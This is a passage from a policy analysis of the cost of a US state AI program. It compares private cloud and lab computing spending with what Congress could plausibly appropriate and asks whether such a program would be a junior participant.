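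Buying the site would be a one-time cost of perhaps twice that. Oracle's $28.5 billion of capex for the quarter, divided by the 850 megawatts it delivered, is about $34 billion per gigawatt, or about $21 billion for the six buildings. This estimate is crude because the $28.5 billion includes work on unfinished sites and leaves out hardware that customers supplied. Still, it suggests that a government that kept the machines busy for five or six years would pay much less to own them than to rent them, even after paying for power and staff.

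It would also be buying in a seller's market. Magouyrk said that 97.9% of Oracle's GPUs were in use, and that when contracts ended that quarter, existing or new customers paid 20% more. Most of those GPUs were at least four years old.

A site like this is enough to train a frontier model, and three months' rent for the training run would be about $2.5 billion, even if it used all six buildings. But a lab also needs computers for the experiments that come first, and OpenAI will spend about five times the site's yearly rent on computing in 2026.

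### Counting the same machine twice

Adding the labs' $110 billion to the cloud companies' $777 billion would overstate total private spending because it would count some spending twice. In Abilene, Texas, for example, Oracle buys about $21 billion of equipment and buildings, which it records as capex. OpenAI then pays Oracle about $10 billion a year to use them, and Oracle recovers what it spent through that rent. Adding capex to lab budgets gives $31 billion in the first year and a cumulative $71 billion after five years, although the equipment and buildings cost $21 billion.

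A lab can depend almost entirely on other companies' hardware. According to its accounts, Anthropic's capex for the first half of 2026 was $482 million, about a twentieth of what it spent on computing.

Spending can be counted a third time when a supplier also invests in its customer. Amazon put $8.0 billion into Anthropic through convertible notes between 2023 and 2025, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, and Anthropic is one of Amazon's largest buyers of computing. Adding together Amazon's investment, Anthropic's payments for computing and Amazon's spending on data centers would count some of the same dollars three times.

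Some payments by labs, however, are not already counted in the five companies' capex. SpaceX is not among the five, so the $777 billion excludes both its Memphis data centers and Anthropic's rent for them. Parekh's *Anthropic's $750 Billion Compute Bill* (2026), a breakdown of the draft filing, attributes $252 billion of the $750 billion to Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Up to $86 billion is for two smaller cloud companies, Nscale and Lambda. At least $160 billion more is for Broadcom AI chips that Anthropic would buy or lease itself. Tully describes this as a new approach for Anthropic, which until recently relied on its landlords to provide the chips. As this approach spreads, the five companies' capex will become a less complete measure of spending on frontier AI.

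A safe estimate uses either capital spending or lab bills, not both. Capital spending measures how much hardware companies are adding, while a lab's bill measures what it costs to run the lab for a year.

### Four benchmarks

| Benchmark | $ billions a year | What the money buys |
|---|---|---|
| All five companies | about 800 | Long-lived assets of every kind |
| One company | about 160 on average, from 85 at Oracle to 220 at Amazon | The same, for one owner |
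| One leading lab's computing | 40–50 | A year's use of machines for research, training and inference |
| One leading site | about 10 | A year's use of enough machines to train a frontier model |

The first two are purchases and the last two are rents, so dividing one kind by the other gives a misleading ratio. A comparison of Abilene with all capex, for example, should use its $21 billion price rather than its $10 billion rent.

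The cost of a state program to keep up with the frontier, without selling anything to the public, would fall between the third and fourth benchmarks. Research and training take about half of OpenAI's $50 billion and 60% to 73% of Anthropic's $40 billion, or $25–30 billion a year at either lab. The program would also have to pay researchers and buy data. OpenAI's research costs other than computing were about $11 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI's figures. The total would be $35–40 billion a year, about a twentieth of the headline $800 billion and more than four times the budget of the Office of Science.

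That is the cost in 2026, and it is rising much faster than total capex. If Anthropic's computing bill for the next twelve months is close to the $70 billion it has already committed, and research keeps its present share, matching that one lab's research computing would cost $42–51 billion, not including scientists' salaries.

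## Testing what Congress could appropriate

Congress could plausibly give a government program enough money to rent one leading AI site for a year. Matching one leading lab's computing bill in the program's first year would cost $150–180 billion, about as much as the 2025 reconciliation law gave to defense. Matching all five companies would cost about $2.9 trillion, or 40% of annual federal spending.

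These sums are several times larger than the benchmarks they have to reach because the Treasury pays out only part of an appropriation in its first year, and a program has to pay for more than computers.

### How the test works

The test multiplies three numbers to get the money a program could spend on computing in its first year:

new budget authority × share paid out in the first year × share left for computing

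The benchmarks from the previous section are about $800 billion a year for all five companies, $160 billion for an average one of them, $40–50 billion for one leading lab's computing and $10 billion for one leading site. The first two are the right comparison for a program that buys its machines, and the last two for one that rents them.

The first number should include only new money, which is hard to identify. The Congressional Budget Office found in *DoD's 2026 Budget Request and Plan for Funding* (2026) that DoD's 2026 request for research and procurement was 18% above the 2025 level after inflation. Without the one-time reconciliation money it was 9% below, so some of that money replaced regular funding. For example, the Department of Defense's own table shows that the Space Force's regular research request fell by $3.1 billion while reconciliation added $13.5 billion, so more than a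 fifth of the addition offset the cut.

The second number depends on what the money buys. The Department of Defense's *National Defense Budget Estimates for FY 2025* (2024) lists how fast the department expects to pay out an extra dollar in each of its accounts.

| Account | First year | Second year | Third year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act purchases, which expand the supply of critical goods | 55% | 20% | 15% |
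| Defense-wide research and development | 39% | 37% | 20% |
| Defense-wide procurement | 17% | 38% | 23% |
| Defense-wide military construction | 2.5% | 17% | 25% |

The test uses DoD's spending rate for research, 39%. A program that rents cloud computing would probably spend at about that rate, because cloud time counts as the conduct of research. A program that built its own data centers would spend far more slowly if it followed the usual rules for military buildings. The test also applies the 39% to civilian agencies, which is a rough assumption, since even within DoD the research rate ranges from 21% in the Navy to 49% in the Space Force.

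Keeping up with a leading lab's research would cost $35–40 billion a year. Computing would account for about 70% of that, or $25–30 billion, and most of the rest would go to researchers and data.

Multiplying 39% by 70% gives 27%. In the first year, a program could therefore spend about $2.7 billion on computing for every $10 billion Congress appropriates.

### One case in full

The 2025 reconciliation law is a useful case because it is recent and the research money in it was a single large addition. DoD planned to put $37.1 billion of it into research and development. If Congress gave the same amount to a state AI program, the calculation would go as follows:

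1. New budget authority is $37.1 billion.
2. The Treasury pays out 39% of it in the first year, or $14.4 billion.
3. The program spends 70% of that on computing, or $10.1 billion.
4. That is just enough to rent one leading site. It is 20–25% of a leading lab's computing bill, 6% of an average company's capital spending and 1.3% of the five companies' total.

At the rates Meta pays on long contracts, $10.1 billion a year would rent the program the equivalent of about 860,000 Nvidia H100 chips. OpenAI had twice that number at the end of 2025 and, if Epoch AI's forecast is right, will have about eight times that number at the end of 2026.

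The program's computing budget would also fall, to about $9.5 billion in the second year and $5.2 billion in the third. The program could therefore keep the whole site for nearly two years, and then about half of it for a third year.

A one-time sum suits a purchase better. Buying a site like Oracle's in Abilene costs about $21 billion, which would leave $16 billion of the $37.1 billion for electricity, staff and research. But the program would have to wait for its computers, because in the first year it would have only $4.4 billion for computing at the procurement rate, or about $0.6 billion at the construction rate.

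### Eight sums and what they reach

The next table shows the same calculation for eight sums, from smallest to largest. The last two columns show the results if Congress appropriates the same amount every year. By the third year, the Treasury is making payments from three appropriations at once, and they total about 96% of the annual amount.

| Case | New budget authority, $ billions | Computing in year 1, $ billions | Reached in year 1 | Computing in year 3, $ billions | Reached in year 3, at 2026 levels |
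|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% rise for the Office of Science | 0.84 | 0.2 | Nothing | 0.6 | Nothing |
| Whole Office of Science budget | 8.4 | 2.3 | Nothing | 5.6 | Nothing |
| DoD research money in the 2025 reconciliation law | 37.1 | 10 | One site | 25 | One site |
| A tenth of the 2027 defense increase | 44 | 12 | One site | 29 | One site |
| Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP | 122 | 33 | One site | 82 | One lab |
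| All federal research money | 215–220 | 59 | One lab | 146 | One lab |
| Half of the 2027 defense increase | 220 | 60 | One lab | 147 | One lab |
| Apollo's peak share of GDP | 244 | 66 | One lab | 164 | One company |

A 10% increase in the Office of Science's budget would be enough to rent a leading site for about eight days. The office's whole budget would rent it for 12 weeks, a little less than the three-month figure used earlier for a training run, but the country would have to stop funding its particle accelerators and fusion research. All federal research money would cover one lab's computing bill, but the National Institutes of Health and every other federal research program would have to close.

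The $33 billion in the Manhattan Project case would cover the $25–30 billion that a leading lab spends on research and training. It falls short of the lab's full computing bill, which also includes the cost of serving customers.

None of the eight sums reaches an average company's spending in the first year, and changing the assumptions makes little difference. If the Treasury could pay out the whole appropriation at once, only the Apollo case would reach that level. No sum would reach the five companies' total under any assumption, since even the full $244 billion is less than a third of it.

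The third-year results overstate the program's relative size because they compare its future spending with 2026 benchmarks. Anthropic has already committed to spending an average of about $116 billion a year from late 2027 to the end of 2030, mostly on computing. A program the size of the Manhattan Project would have $82 billion in its third year, so by then it would probably be spending less than Anthropic alone.

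### Epoch AI's study of a national project

Berg and Ho reached a much more optimistic result with the last of these sums. They thought a training run of 2e29 operations (a 2 followed by 29 zeros) would be possible by the end of 2027. That was about 500 times the computing used to train Grok 3, the largest model when they wrote in July 2025, and they thought it would put the US about two years ahead of the existing trend.

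They got there by two routes. The first starts from money:

1. The project spends $244 billion a year for three years, 80% of it on hardware.
2. Each dollar buys chips that can do 22 billion operations a second, as the H100 did, and chips improve by 30% a year for the same price.
3. The project uses all of them for one run of 100 days, at 40% of their top speed. Using less precise arithmetic doubles the number of operations.

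This gives 1.2e29 operations. The second estimate starts from Nvidia's sales. If American purchases followed the trend, at about $230 billion of hardware a year, the country would have the equivalent of 27 million H100s, which could perform about 3e29 operations in 100 days. The headline figure lies between the two estimates.

The second route, pooling, needs no extra chips because it puts the machines that American companies were going to buy anyway under one organization. According to the study, this would multiply the computing available to the largest project by four or five and bring a year of progress, which is half of the total gain.

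Epoch AI's later figures support that part of the argument. At the end of 2025, the five leading labs together had 3.5 times as much computing power as OpenAI, the largest of them. OpenAI's spending on computing roughly triples each year, so a single project that pooled the five labs' computing power would still have a lead of about a year.

The part of the study that depends on money is already out of date. In 2025, an Apollo-sized federal budget of $244 billion looked like a way to get ahead of private industry. Eighteen months later, it would be well under half of the roughly $580 billion that the five cloud companies will spend on AI infrastructure in 2026. Companies around the world are adding about 32 million H100 equivalents this year, more than the study expected an American project to have by the end of 2027.

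The study also treats $244 billion a year as cash, but DoD spends each appropriation over several years. At DoD's payout rates, suppliers would receive about $513 billion within three years from three annual appropriations of that size, instead of $732 billion. To spend $244 billion in the first year, Congress would have to appropriate about $630 billion.

Berg and Ho considered electricity less of an obstacle than money or chips. The 27 million chips would draw 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average, but companies already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired power in 2027. Berg and Ho thought the government could use the Defense Production Act to put its orders for power plant equipment ahead of others.

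They acknowledged three potential problems. A war over Taiwan, one of the likelier reasons for starting such a project, could cut off the supply of chips. A buyer that large would push up prices, an effect they left out of the calculation. And a lab cannot go straight to a run hundreds of times larger than its last one, because it first needs smaller runs to find out what breaks.

### What Congress has paid for before

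The best evidence on ordinary AI budgets is a spending target that Congress missed. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up, urged it to double non-defense spending on AI research every year, reaching $16 billion in fiscal 2025 and $32 billion in fiscal 2026. According to CSIS, the government spent about $3.3 billion in fiscal 2025, about a fifth of that year's target. That is less than the $4 billion the commission's schedule implies for fiscal 2023.

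The commission was respected, and it recommended a specific amount before the worst of the recent pressure on science budgets. Even the full $32 billion would have been slightly less than the cost of one leading site in the test, and the commission wanted to spend it on research across many fields of AI rather than on one large model.

The Office of Science has a similar history. PolicyRisk's *§18655 Authorization of Appropriations* reproduces a law that authorizes $10.5 billion for the office in fiscal 2026 and $10.8 billion in fiscal 2027. Congress appropriated $8.4 billion for 2026, so it could have given the office a quarter more without exceeding the authorized amount. The gap between authorized and appropriated funding has grown from about $0.8 billion in 2023 to about $2.1 billion now. Even the Energy Sciences Coalition, which lobbies for the office, has asked for only $9.5 billion,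 13% above the current budget. A 10% rise is plausible, but it is close to the most that the office's supporters request.

Congress can also move very large sums very quickly.

| Law | Amount | Time from proposal to law |
|---|---|---|
| Bank rescue, October 2008 | Up to $700 billion | Two weeks |
| CARES Act for the pandemic, March 2020 | About $2.2 trillion | Just over a week |
| Two laws with military aid for Ukraine, September and December 2022 | $35.7 billion for DoD | About four to six weeks each |
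| Reconciliation law, July 2025 | $156 billion for defense | About three months |

Either the $700 billion bank rescue or the pandemic law would have been large enough to cover the Apollo case. But the $700 billion was a ceiling on what the Treasury could pay for banks' assets and shares, and the government later recovered most of what it spent. The pandemic law mainly sent money to households and existing businesses. Neither required an agency to build a new technical organization.

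The CHIPS Act, which subsidizes semiconductor factories, is closer in subject but took much longer to fund. Congress authorized the subsidies in January 2021 and did not fund them until August 2022, when it provided about $53 billion over five years. It took this long even though both parties supported the subsidies, China was an obvious rival, and a chip shortage had stopped car factories.

The fastest laws followed an emergency that voters could see. The 2025 law did not, but one party controlled the White House and both chambers, and nearly all its members wanted more money for defense. An AI program of $100 billion or more would probably need either a visible emergency or similarly broad support within a party that controls both branches. The most likely emergencies are a Chinese breakthrough or a serious AI-enabled attack, and either could change opinion in Congress within days. Without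 an emergency, it is realistic to expect an extra few billion dollars a year.

### The fight over the 2027 defense increase

The 2027 defense request is the largest pool of new money before Congress, so it is the most natural place to look for an AI program. The total would rise by about $440 billion. Agarwal's *White House Once Again Proposes Massive Cuts to Scientific Research and Education* puts the increase at $445 billion.

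Most of that depends on the $350 billion that the President wants through reconciliation, and the plan is in trouble. In July, House Republicans proposed a package with only $60 billion for defense (Mesa 2026, *Trump pushes $350B military bill*), and the House adopted the budget resolution for it by two votes. The Senate did not vote on a budget resolution before the midterm elections. On November 12 the President told Senate Republicans to pass the full amount "IMMEDIATELY", before Democrats take control of both chambers in January. Senate Republicans promised to try, but they can lose only three votes. Rand Paul has said he will oppose the bill, and Josh Hawley does not support it.

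Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, said a $350 billion bill is "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026). Rogers thought a smaller bill might still pass to cover the costs of military operations in Venezuela and Iran. Rainey (2026), in *Trump Renews Call for $350 Billion Defense Package*, describes the full $1.5 trillion as a long shot and reports that some Defense Department officials are already working with Congress on a smaller budget.

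Half of the increase, $220 billion, is not a plausible source of funding for an AI program, because Congress may not approve an increase that large for all military purposes combined.

A tenth of that amount, $44 billion, could in principle fit inside the regular defense bill. According to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, the committee has already moved into its bill nearly $69 billion that the administration first requested as one-time money. But an AI program would compete with other defense priorities. The same document lists $47.2 billion for additional munitions, after a war with Iran used up much of the stockpile, and $9.4 billion of the moved money for the Golden Dome missile shield. A $44 billion AI program would need about as high a priority as replacing the missiles, and the administration's request includes no such program.

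For comparison, the four largest cloud companies added nearly twice that amount to their 2026 spending plans during the year, by Fitzgerald's figures.

### Sixty votes or reconciliation

Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate, so regular appropriations nearly always need support from both parties. Either party can use this rule to press an unrelated demand. In July, nearly every Democratic senator voted against advancing the annual defense policy bill, partly because of the war with Iran, and the motion fell short of 60 votes. The same kind of dispute could hold up an AI program inside a defense bill.

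Reconciliation avoids the 60-vote rule, but according to Harvard's summary, the procedure is complex and slow, and the bills can deal only with spending and revenue. Congress could use one to fund a state program but could not easily use it to give the program new powers over chips or private data centers, because Senate rules let members strike provisions whose effect on the budget is incidental.

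The 2025 law divided DoD's funds among 13 broad purposes instead of the usual accounts, which CBO says left the department more freedom than normal in how to spend the money. That flexibility would help a new program whose needs change every few months.

In January, Republicans lose the option of using reconciliation. Democrats could then start their own reconciliation bill, but the President could veto it. Until at least 2029, an AI appropriation of any size will almost certainly need both parties' agreement.

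### Stopgap laws and the first year

The current stopgap law runs out on December 11, and Congress has not finished the 12 regular bills. Another stopgap is most likely, according to *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026). Senator Mike Rounds, who sits on the Appropriations Committee, expects the next one to last until February or March, and the administration has reportedly suggested March 31.

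Stopgap laws normally forbid agencies to start programs that Congress did not fund the year before. A state AI program could begin under a stopgap law only if Congress wrote in an exception, known as an anomaly. The White House has sent Congress a list of the exceptions it wants, including ones for extra defense money, Golden Dome and firefighting.

Delay also changes the result of the test. If Congress funded a program at the end of March, half the fiscal year would be gone, and the leading labs would have spent those six months expanding. If payments were spread evenly, the $37.1 billion case would provide about $5 billion for computing in that first fiscal year, half the rent of a leading site.

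DoD began fiscal 2026 with $382.4 billion from earlier years that it had not yet committed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Department of Defense Appropriations*. Congress provided that money for particular purposes, such as ships and military construction, so DoD cannot freely spend it on new programs. A president who wanted to start a small AI program without waiting for Congress might still try to redirect some of it, as the administration did to pay troops during the 2025 shutdown, but the legal risk would be considerable.

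### Paying again every year

Congress usually votes on research money one year at a time, while a company can sign a decade-long computing contract. A federal program that needs $30 billion this year has no assurance of getting anything next year, so suppliers would either charge more for that risk or prefer private customers.

Buying machines outright reduces the problem, because a completed purchase can't be canceled. DoD's "full funding" rules for large purchases fit this approach. Congress approves enough money at the start to finish a ship or a building, even if the last payment comes a decade later. A program buying a $21 billion site would need the full amount up front, but it would not have to return to Congress halfway through construction. It would still need new money every year for power, staff and replacement chips.

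Increasing a program's budget is harder than renewing it. To keep pace with Anthropic's research, a program would need its computing budget to rise by about 70% over the next twelve months. By comparison, the Office of Science's budget rose by 2% in fiscal 2026.

### The deficit

The government already borrows heavily. The American Action Forum, a think tank, estimates that deficits under the President's 2027 budget would total $26.6 trillion over ten years on CBO's assumptions, an average of nearly $2.7 trillion a year. A program the size of the Manhattan Project would add about 5% to that average, and one the size of Apollo about 9%.

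The country could therefore borrow the money if Congress wanted to, but the part of the budget that Congress votes on each year would be a constraint. Most of the about $7.4 trillion in federal spending in fiscal 2026 goes to Social Security, Medicare and other programs outside that part. The Congressional Research Service's *President’s FY2027 Budget Request in Historical Context* notes that the share Congress controls each year has been shrinking.

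For 2027 the President requested $660 billion for all non-defense agencies. If Congress refused to borrow more, a $122 billion AI program would take 18% of that, and an Apollo-sized program would take 37%. Members would have to defend the spending to constituents who rely on the same money for veterans' hospitals and air traffic control, while private companies were building similar machines with their own money.

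## Judging whether a state program would be a junior participant

Any state program Congress is likely to approve would have less money and computing power than a single leading lab. Whether it would also have less say over what gets built depends more on the law than on its budget. Governments can already stop companies from doing many things, but getting a particular frontier model built is much harder for them.

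"Junior" can therefore mean three different things:

- Share of spending: the program is junior if it spends less on computing for frontier AI in a year than the largest private lab.
- Share of AI computing: it is junior if it has the use of fewer machines than the largest lab.
- Power to decide: it is junior if companies choose which models to train, what the models are for and who may use them, while the government can only accept or refuse the result.

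The tests for spending and computing use one lab as the standard because every program would fail a comparison with the whole industry.

### What the government spends on AI now

Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* has the most detailed recent count of federal AI contracts. The researchers compared batches of contracts from 2022, 2024 and 2026, using records from the data company Leadership Connect. They give further totals in two related articles, *Federal AI Spending in 2026* (Dawson, Denford and Desouza) and *From governance to execution in federal AI policy* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026).

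| | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agencies with AI contracts, out of 441 | 17 | 23 | 28 |
| AI contracts | 472 | 961 | 1,743 |
| Of these, DoD contracts | 254 | 657 | 1,319 |
| Money obligated, $ billions | — | 0.675 | 7.2 |
| Potential value, $ billions | — | 4.6 | 91.8 |

*A dash means no comparable figure.*

The $91.8 billion is what agencies would spend if they used every option and placed every order that the contracts allow. They have committed only 8% of it. Denford and colleagues give $355 million for obligations in 2024, but that must be a mistake, since the 966% increase they report is correct only if the starting figure is $675 million.

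The Department of Defense holds 98.9% of the potential value of federal AI contracts. The Department of Commerce has $197 million in AI contracts, the Department of Health and Human Services $138 million and NASA $45 million.

The count depends heavily on the definition of an AI contract. In the first study of the series, Brookings selected contracts with "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in the description. That rule misses a missile program that uses AI if the description doesn't mention it, and includes a consulting contract that mentions AI but barely involves it. Some of the growth since 2024 may also be relabeling, because vendors now have more reason to use the term. Deltek's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Spending Trends, FY 2022-2024* found $5.6 billion of obligations over three fiscal years, or about $1.9 billion a year, which is nearly three times the Brookings figure for 2024.

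Little of the money pays for frontier AI under any of these counts. Two industry categories (information, and professional and technical services) account for 98% of the spending, according to Dawson and colleagues. The contractors with the largest totals include Palantir, MITRE, Booz Allen Hamilton and SAIC, but none of the five leading labs. Those four mostly build, adapt or advise on systems for agencies.

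DoD's AI budget was also small until recently. GovExec (2025) put it at $1.8–2.5 billion for fiscal 2025, roughly the same as the year before. For fiscal 2026 the department requested $13.4 billion for autonomy, but most of that was for drones and other uncrewed vehicles. Drone spending goes to airframes, engines and sensors, so it is a poor measure of the government's place in frontier AI.

By share of spending, the government is clearly a junior participant today. DoD's $1.8–2.5 billion and the roughly $3.3 billion of non-defense AI research add up to $5–6 billion for fiscal 2025, about a third of OpenAI's computing bill for that year. The $7.2 billion of contract obligations in the 2026 batch is about a seventh of what OpenAI will spend on computing this year.

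Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from a longer record. It counts $20.4 billion of federal AI contracts and grants from 2013 through 2024, compared with $285.9 billion of private AI investment in the US in 2025. Private investment in that one year was 14 times the federal total for all twelve. The $285.9 billion overlaps with the companies' capital spending.

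### Whether private budgets will keep growing faster

Federal AI spending has grown quickly too. Obligations in the Brookings data rose almost elevenfold in two years, or by a factor of about 3.3 a year, which is close to the growth rate of OpenAI's computing bill. Denford and colleagues point out that federal AI spending is growing faster than global AI spending, which will rise 44% in 2026 according to one forecast.

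If the government and OpenAI both triple their spending every year, the ratio between them stays the same and the gap in dollars triples. The government also started from a tiny base. Two more years of tripling would bring federal AI obligations to about $77 billion, more than a third of the federal research budget, and Congress has shown no sign of wanting to spend that much.

However, a state program could build a model as good as the best lab's without matching the whole industry's spending, because most of the world's AI chips are used for other work, as Epoch AI found. This is the strongest objection to comparing the federal research budget with $800 billion, since keeping up with one lab's research would cost $35–40 billion a year.

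That target may rise. Epoch AI expects that the top labs could take a much larger share of the world's computing within a few years. After that, they could grow only about as fast as chip production, which might make them easier to keep up with. But their larger share would also leave less computing for a government to rent.

### Seven supercomputers and who pays for them

The Genesis Mission, led by the Department of Energy, is the nearest thing to a state program. It aims to double the productivity of American research within a decade by connecting the national laboratories' supercomputers, data and experiments with AI. *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (Burt, 2026) reports that the White House announced more than $5 billion in federal commitments to it in July. The department also chose the first 278 projects.

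The 2027 budget request includes $1.2 billion for the mission's machines, which the White House says is for seven AI supercomputers at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois and Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. Zhang (2026), in *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research*, names only Lux, Equinox and Solstice. The other four are probably Oak Ridge's Discovery and the three smaller systems in Argonne's *Argonne expands nation’s AI infrastructure with powerful new supercomputers and public-private partnerships*.

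| Machine | Laboratory | Main suppliers | Size or status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solstice | Argonne | NVIDIA, Oracle | 100,000 GPUs planned |
| Equinox | Argonne | NVIDIA, Oracle | 10,000 GPUs, with delivery planned for 2026 |
| Three smaller systems | Argonne | NVIDIA, HPE, World Wide Technology | Announced in 2025 |
| Lux | Oak Ridge | AMD | On the November 2026 list of the fastest supercomputers |
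| Discovery | Oak Ridge | AMD, HPE | Delivery in 2028, operation in 2029 |

The $1.2 billion could not buy these machines. Oracle's costs in Abilene work out to roughly $70,000–95,000 per GPU, including buildings and power equipment. At that price, Solstice alone would cost $7–9.5 billion. The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence and Quantum FY 2027 Congressional Justification* mentions buying supercomputers, but it explains the increase in terms of running the new machines and improving the laboratories' infrastructure.

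Companies are expected to pay for much of the rest. The Star's *US Department of Energy forms $1 billion supercomputer and AI partnership* (2025) quotes a department official as saying that, for Lux and Discovery, the department hosts the computers, the companies provide the machines and the capital, and both sides share the computing. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* (2025) also describes shared investment and computing power at Argonne but does not give the split. NVIDIA says the arrangement for Solstice includes "industry investments and use cases", so companies will presumably use some of the machine's time for their own work.

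Energy Secretary Chris Wright called this a "commonsense approach", and the department argues that it gets computers running sooner. The terms could be good value. Renting as much computing as Solstice will have would cost about $3 billion a year at the rates Meta pays. If the department got half of the machine's time, its share would be worth about $1.5 billion a year, more than the request for all seven machines.

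The arrangement also protects the laboratories from some of the uncertainty of annual budgets, because they don't need Congress to approve the full price of a machine. But even a nearly free supercomputer needs electricity and staff every year. The $1.2 billion request relies on unspent infrastructure money, which Zhang traces to hydrogen projects, and the House committee's bill doesn't provide that money. The unspent money can be used only once, so the laboratories would have to ask again for 2028.

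Companies have also made smaller gifts to the mission. NVIDIA has promised $1 billion over five years for American research, including the national laboratories (Lilly, 2026, *NVIDIA's $1 Billion Plan Aims To Supercharge America's AI Science Race*). Microsoft has offered $60 million, two thirds of it as credits for its own cloud service. Burt considers Microsoft's contribution negligible.

### The public share of AI computing

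The private sector's share of the world's AI supercomputing rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Public clusters grew by a factor of 1.8 a year and private ones by a factor of 2.7. If private computing keeps gaining at about the same pace, the public share will be 10–12% in 2027.

The public share for 2025 probably overstates how much AI computing governments control, because companies have more reason than public laboratories to keep their clusters secret. A separate Epoch AI dataset on chip ownership supports this, showing that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The other 29% is divided among every other cloud company, SpaceX, most of China's technology industry, and all the world's governments and universities, so the US government's share can be only a small part of it.

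The government looks much stronger on the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers by how fast they solve a large set of equations. In November 2025 the Department of Energy ran the three fastest machines on the list, as the House Science Committee notes. But the test uses high-precision arithmetic, which matters much more for simulating a nuclear weapon than for training an AI model. Entry is also voluntary, and most AI companies don't submit their largest clusters. Lux came 14th on this November's list (Roach, 2026, *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers*), but that rank shows very little about its place among the world's AI machines.

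Chip counts are a better guide. Solstice's 100,000 GPUs would equal about 250,000 H100s, at the same rate of conversion as for Abilene. That is:

- between a third and a half of the computing in the six finished buildings at Abilene
- about 14% of the computing OpenAI used at the end of 2025, and about 4% of what it will probably use at the end of 2026
- about three days' worth of the AI computing that companies around the world are adding this year

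Solstice is therefore substantial compared with one leading site but small compared with a lab's whole fleet. Oracle delivered more GPUs to Abilene between June and August than Solstice will have.

### Chips, power and aging machines

A government that wanted more than Solstice would be in line behind other buyers. Alphabet alone has $924 billion of purchase commitments, and Microsoft has turned to AMD, which supplies Oak Ridge, for large clusters (Morgan (2026), in *Microsoft Taps AMD For At Scale AI CPU And GPU Clusters*). Electricity is just as hard to get. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*, describes a campus with enough planned power for nearly 50 machines the size of Solstice.

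The DX rating that the US-China commission proposed in 2024 would put a government order ahead of Alphabet's or Microsoft's, but Congress would still have to fund the order. If the government took a large share of a year's chips this way, it would also delay the American companies it presumably wants to see ahead of China's.

Holding a place in the queue doesn't guarantee that a company will get its computers. Oracle's planned campus in New Mexico, Project Jupiter, depends on a gas pipeline that won't be ready until February 2027, after the state twice refused its route, according to *Pipeline for $165 Billion Oracle Data Center Delayed to Next Year* (Stan, 2026). The national laboratories already have sites and power connections, though hardly enough for a campus of that size.

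Machines also lose their relative position long before they wear out. Suppose a state program had 10% of the world's AI computing and then bought nothing for two years while everyone else's computing tripled each year. Its share would fall to under 4% after one year and about 1% after two, even if every machine still worked. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the cost of the leading AI supercomputer has roughly doubled each year, so keeping the same position also gets more expensive. This is hard to do on a government timetable. The Department of Energy, for example, announced its Discovery supercomputer in October 2025 and expects it to start work in 2029.

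Renting avoids the problem of aging machines, because the cloud company has to replace them. Renting would not by itself make a state program a junior participant, since the leading labs also do it. OpenAI, for example, uses machines that Oracle supplies in Abilene.

OpenAI rents the machines it uses and decides what to train on them, while the Department of Energy gets an undisclosed share of machines that companies have largely paid for. A state program could rent on OpenAI's terms if it had as much money as OpenAI and could find enough idle machines.

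### Who decides what gets built

The Manhattan Project's managers chose the design, owned the factories and controlled the result. A state AI program could have a large budget without that much control, or a small budget and a good deal of influence, because the power to stop a project is different from the power to direct it.

Governments can block projects and restrict companies without an AI budget of their own. New Mexico held up a $165 billion project by refusing a pipeline route. Congress could require a license to train or release a frontier model, and the companies would have to comply even if the government owned no GPUs. Comparing budgets doesn't measure this power.

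Law alone makes it easier for the government to restrict a company's work than to direct it. Congress can forbid a release, but it can't easily compel a company's best researchers to contribute good ideas to someone else's project. The government can secure chips through priority ratings and work through contracts, but it has to pay for both.

As a customer, the government has some of this power, but less than the contract totals suggest. Anthropic earned about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than twice the $7.2 billion that all federal agencies have obligated to all their AI contractors in the 2026 batch. A leading lab would not want to lose federal business, but it could survive without it. The government has more influence as a customer over companies such as Palantir and Booz Allen Hamilton, which depend on federal purchasing and don't train frontier models.

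DoD is the exception among federal buyers because it holds nearly all the potential contract value and could commit far more under contracts it has already signed. If it placed a quarter of those possible orders, about $23 billion, with frontier labs in one year, it would be one of their largest customers. But the contracts are not written for that, and Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

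To use either kind of power well, the government needs people who can judge what the labs have built. The federal office for this is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026) describes a 2027 request that would raise the Center's budget from about $11 million to $27 million. The increase would fund evaluations of American and foreign models, including for national security threats. The wider AI program would gain 34 staff.

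The center's $27 million budget for the year would cover one day's rent at a site like Abilene. Testing a model costs far less than training one, so the center doesn't need a lab's budget. But an office this small will depend on the labs for access to models, and probably for much of its information. The same budget request would cut the institute's total funding by more than half.

The government has legal authority over the companies, and Congress could expand it within a week if it agreed on a bill. But the government is junior to the companies in almost everything it would need to direct frontier development itself. A larger appropriation would help. Hiring a few hundred people who understand the models would also help, at a tiny fraction of the cost.

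### Programs that don't need the largest model

Being a junior participant matters a great deal in a race to artificial general intelligence, which the commission proposed, but much less for most other things a government might want from AI.

In *Computing Commons*, a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, Davies and Vipra (2025) study "public compute", government-funded programs that give particular groups access to computing. They argue that control of large-scale computing helps determine who can take part in AI development at all. A program that gave university researchers time on 10,000 GPUs could let more people take part, even with far less computing power than the leading AI developers have.

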